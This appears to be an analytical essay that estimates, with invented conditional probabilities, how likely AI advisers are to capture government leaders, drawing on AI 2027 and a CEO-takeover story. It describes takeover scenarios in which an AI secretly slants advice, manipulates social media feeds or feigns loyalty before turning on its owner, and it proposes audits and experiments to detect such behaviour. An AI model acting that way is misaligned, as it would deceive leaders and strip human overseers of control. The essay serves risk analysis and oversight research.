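Even if each of the six links is fairly likely, all six together may not be. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one large country by 2035. Each is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it have held.

| Link | Probability, given the earlier links | All links so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is good enough | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Leaders consult it | 80% | 72% |
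| 3. They defer | 50% | 36% |
| 4. Aims differ | 40% | 14% |
| 5. Decisions shift unnoticed | 40% | 6% |
| 6. The shifts add up to control | 30% | 1.7% |

No single step is far-fetched, but the whole chain has less than a 2% chance. A more worried reader who gave each of the last four steps a 70% chance would put the whole chain at 17%. The 2021 record hardly tested those four steps, so we can't use it to judge which estimate is closer to the truth.

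The probabilities have to be conditional because the links affect one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes a much better adviser than any human. If it does, there is an 80% chance that leaders defer to it, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance, so the overall chance that they defer is 45%. Multiplying 50% by 45% ignores the connection and gives about 23% for both happening, but the right answer is 50% times 80%, or 40%.

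Connections between assumptions can also make a story less likely. Kastner's story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, since a developer who can't check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether training worked. If each assumption has a 50% chance on its own, the chance of both is 25% when they are independent, but only 10% if the second has a 20% chance once the first is true. The story also requires one company to have a commanding lead and its chief executive to want power. The team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, provided no AI takes over first, range from 2% to 20%.

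A long chain of steps can also make a danger look too small. If a 30% step is split in two, the parts should still multiply to 30%, for example 60% and then 50%. Someone who judges each part in isolation may give each 40% and end up at 16%. There may also be other routes to the same outcome, such as a leader who knowingly hands over power, and their probabilities have to be added.

The chance of capture also depends on the number of countries. Suppose 20 governments use the same few models, so that the first and fourth links hold for all of them or none, while the other links hold or fail independently in each country. With the figures in the table, the chance that at least one government loses control is about 23%. The capture of a mid-sized country's government would be serious, but much less so than the control over the United States and China that *AI 2027* describes.

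### Does a forecast about voters apply to ministers?

Kokotajlo's 2021 story depended on mass persuasion, and most of the propagandists whose results are known couldn't get people to read their material. An AI adviser doesn't have this problem, because the minister it advises starts the conversation. It also needs to influence far fewer people. Changing the result of a national election can take hundreds of thousands of votes, but in *AI 2027* two members switching sides would have reversed the committee's 6–4 decision. The failure of mass propaganda is therefore weak evidence against AI advisers capturing leaders.

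For the same reason, evidence that AI can persuade the public doesn't transfer easily to leaders. A model that moves the average survey answer by nine points may still fail to get a particular general to approve a particular plan. Ministers have staff, rivals and opponents who gain by finding fault with their decisions, whereas nobody checks the answers people give when they talk to a chatbot in an experiment.

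The 2021 record casts more doubt on Kastner's story, which also relies on mass persuasion. In it, Agent-5 quietly adjusts social media feeds to make one man popular. The 2021 claim that companies would tune their feeds to change how users behave scored 0. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that anyone could shift power on that scale without the losers noticing. The commenter thought the AI would have to manipulate the media fairly openly and then discredit its critics. That might still work, but the takeover would no longer be quiet.

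AI's political influence could also lag behind its capability. Campaigns adopted AI widely about two years later than Kokotajlo forecast, and some of his other missed forecasts may still come true by 2030. A lag supports the scenarios' prediction that AI advisors will gain influence over leaders, but undermines their timing. In *AI 2027*, officials get access to Agent-5 in December 2027 and depend on it within months. If governments took two years longer, other companies could catch up, auditors could test the advice, and at least one election might bring in people who had never used it.

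Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives another reason for caution. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment count only the feedback that makes things worse, in which AI makes people less necessary, they lose influence, and institutions then adopt more AI. He thinks these accounts leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

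His criticism fits the 2021 record well, since Kokotajlo was often right about what would become possible but less often about who would act on it. It fits *AI 2027* less well, because that story includes plenty of opposition. A whistleblower leaks a warning, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, but the opposition loses. Jedlička's historical comparisons give good reason to expect resistance, but they can't show that it would succeed.

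### The forecasts that people remember

People still read *What 2026 looks like* because so much of it came true. Many other forecasts from the same period have probably been forgotten because they were wrong, which makes the ones still read look like stronger evidence of forecasting skill than they are.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. If 100 people each made 14 predictions in 2021, and each prediction had an independent 30% chance of being right, they would get about four right on average. But there would be a 96% chance that at least one person got eight or more. That person would look like a gifted forecaster, but with the same odds they would be expected to get only about four of their next 14 predictions right.

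Nobody knows how many comparable stories people wrote in 2021, so nobody can calculate how much to correct for selection in Kokotajlo's case. Selection is unlikely to explain all of his accuracy, because he gave reasons for his technical forecasts and several were sound.

The selection also probably inflates the success rate of the technical claims in his story, because he became famous for them. His record on the political claims is worse but probably less distorted, because they played little part in his fame and their scores include the failures.

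The best way to avoid the problem is to score the predictions in *AI 2027* itself, since it was famous before anyone could know whether it was right. But its story of captured officials doesn't begin until late 2027, and its authors now expect the underlying technology to arrive later than that.

### How far Kokotajlo and Collier would update

In her 2026 interview, Collier told Kokotajlo that his record made her uneasy, because he had been right about so much and yet she found parts of *AI 2027* implausible, especially in the second half. She asked how much his record should persuade her that he was right in general. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

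He thought *AI 2027* was easier to write than the 2021 story in that it covered fewer years, but harder in that it covered more technological change. The 2021 story went from models that predict text to models that write it, then to models that reason in steps, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds very large teams of AIs, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

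Collier said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo accepted that an unlikely claim needs more support, but thought people were bad at judging what was unlikely. He gave the example of economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. The same reasoning, he argued, would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an Industrial Revolution. He agreed that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

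He also suggested comparing how crazy the 2021 story would have seemed in 2021 with how crazy *AI 2027* seems now. It's a good test, but the answer depends on the subject, because his boldest technical claims did well while his boldest political claims did badly. Every transition he listed for Collier was technical, so the record supports his "not zero" well for the arrival of powerful AI, but much less for what officials will do with it.

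Both of them also felt that "sensible moderates" had a poor record on AI. That is a reason to distrust confident dismissals of AI's capabilities, but it doesn't favour any particular political scenario.

### What would change the estimate

More evidence about the untested links could come from official records, experiments and audits.

| Link | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
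| 2. Leaders consult AI on weighty choices | Released chat logs show ministers asking what to do about budgets, wars or appointments before they decide | Logs from several governments show mostly drafting and background reading |
| 3. They defer when they can't check | Officials in an experiment follow advice with planted errors, or overrule their AI less each year without checking it more | Officials catch most planted errors, and still seek separate human advice on major decisions |
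| 4. Aims differ | An audit or a leak reveals hidden training or instructions that favour the owner | Auditors who have proved that they can find deliberately planted loyalties search the real systems and find none |
| 5. Decisions shift unnoticed | In a government exercise, a secretly slanted adviser changes decisions and no one on the staff spots it | Staff usually spot the slant, for example by asking a rival company's model the same question |
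| 6. The shifts add up to control | Decisions in many departments move towards one company's interests, and the government can't switch to another supplier | Governments change suppliers without much trouble, and courts or legislatures overturn decisions that AI shaped |

Some of these observations are far stronger evidence than others. Leaders on the way to being captured would almost certainly consult AI every day, but leaders in a good future probably would too. If the chances were 95% and 85%, learning that leaders consult AI daily would raise a 2% estimate of capture to only 2.2%. Hidden instructions that favoured the owner would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding them were 30% in a world heading for capture and 2% otherwise, finding them would raise the same estimate to about 23%.

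The AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to a chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him. Auditors therefore need to practise on models in which someone else has planted loyalties.

*AI 2027* warns against relying on past misses. In the story, people ignore the few who say that Agent-5 is gathering power, because earlier fears of mass disinformation never came true. This could happen, and the poor record of the 2021 propaganda claims would be a bad reason to skip an audit. But the warning isn't evidence for the story, because people who had heard false alarms would also dismiss new ones if the AI were harmless.
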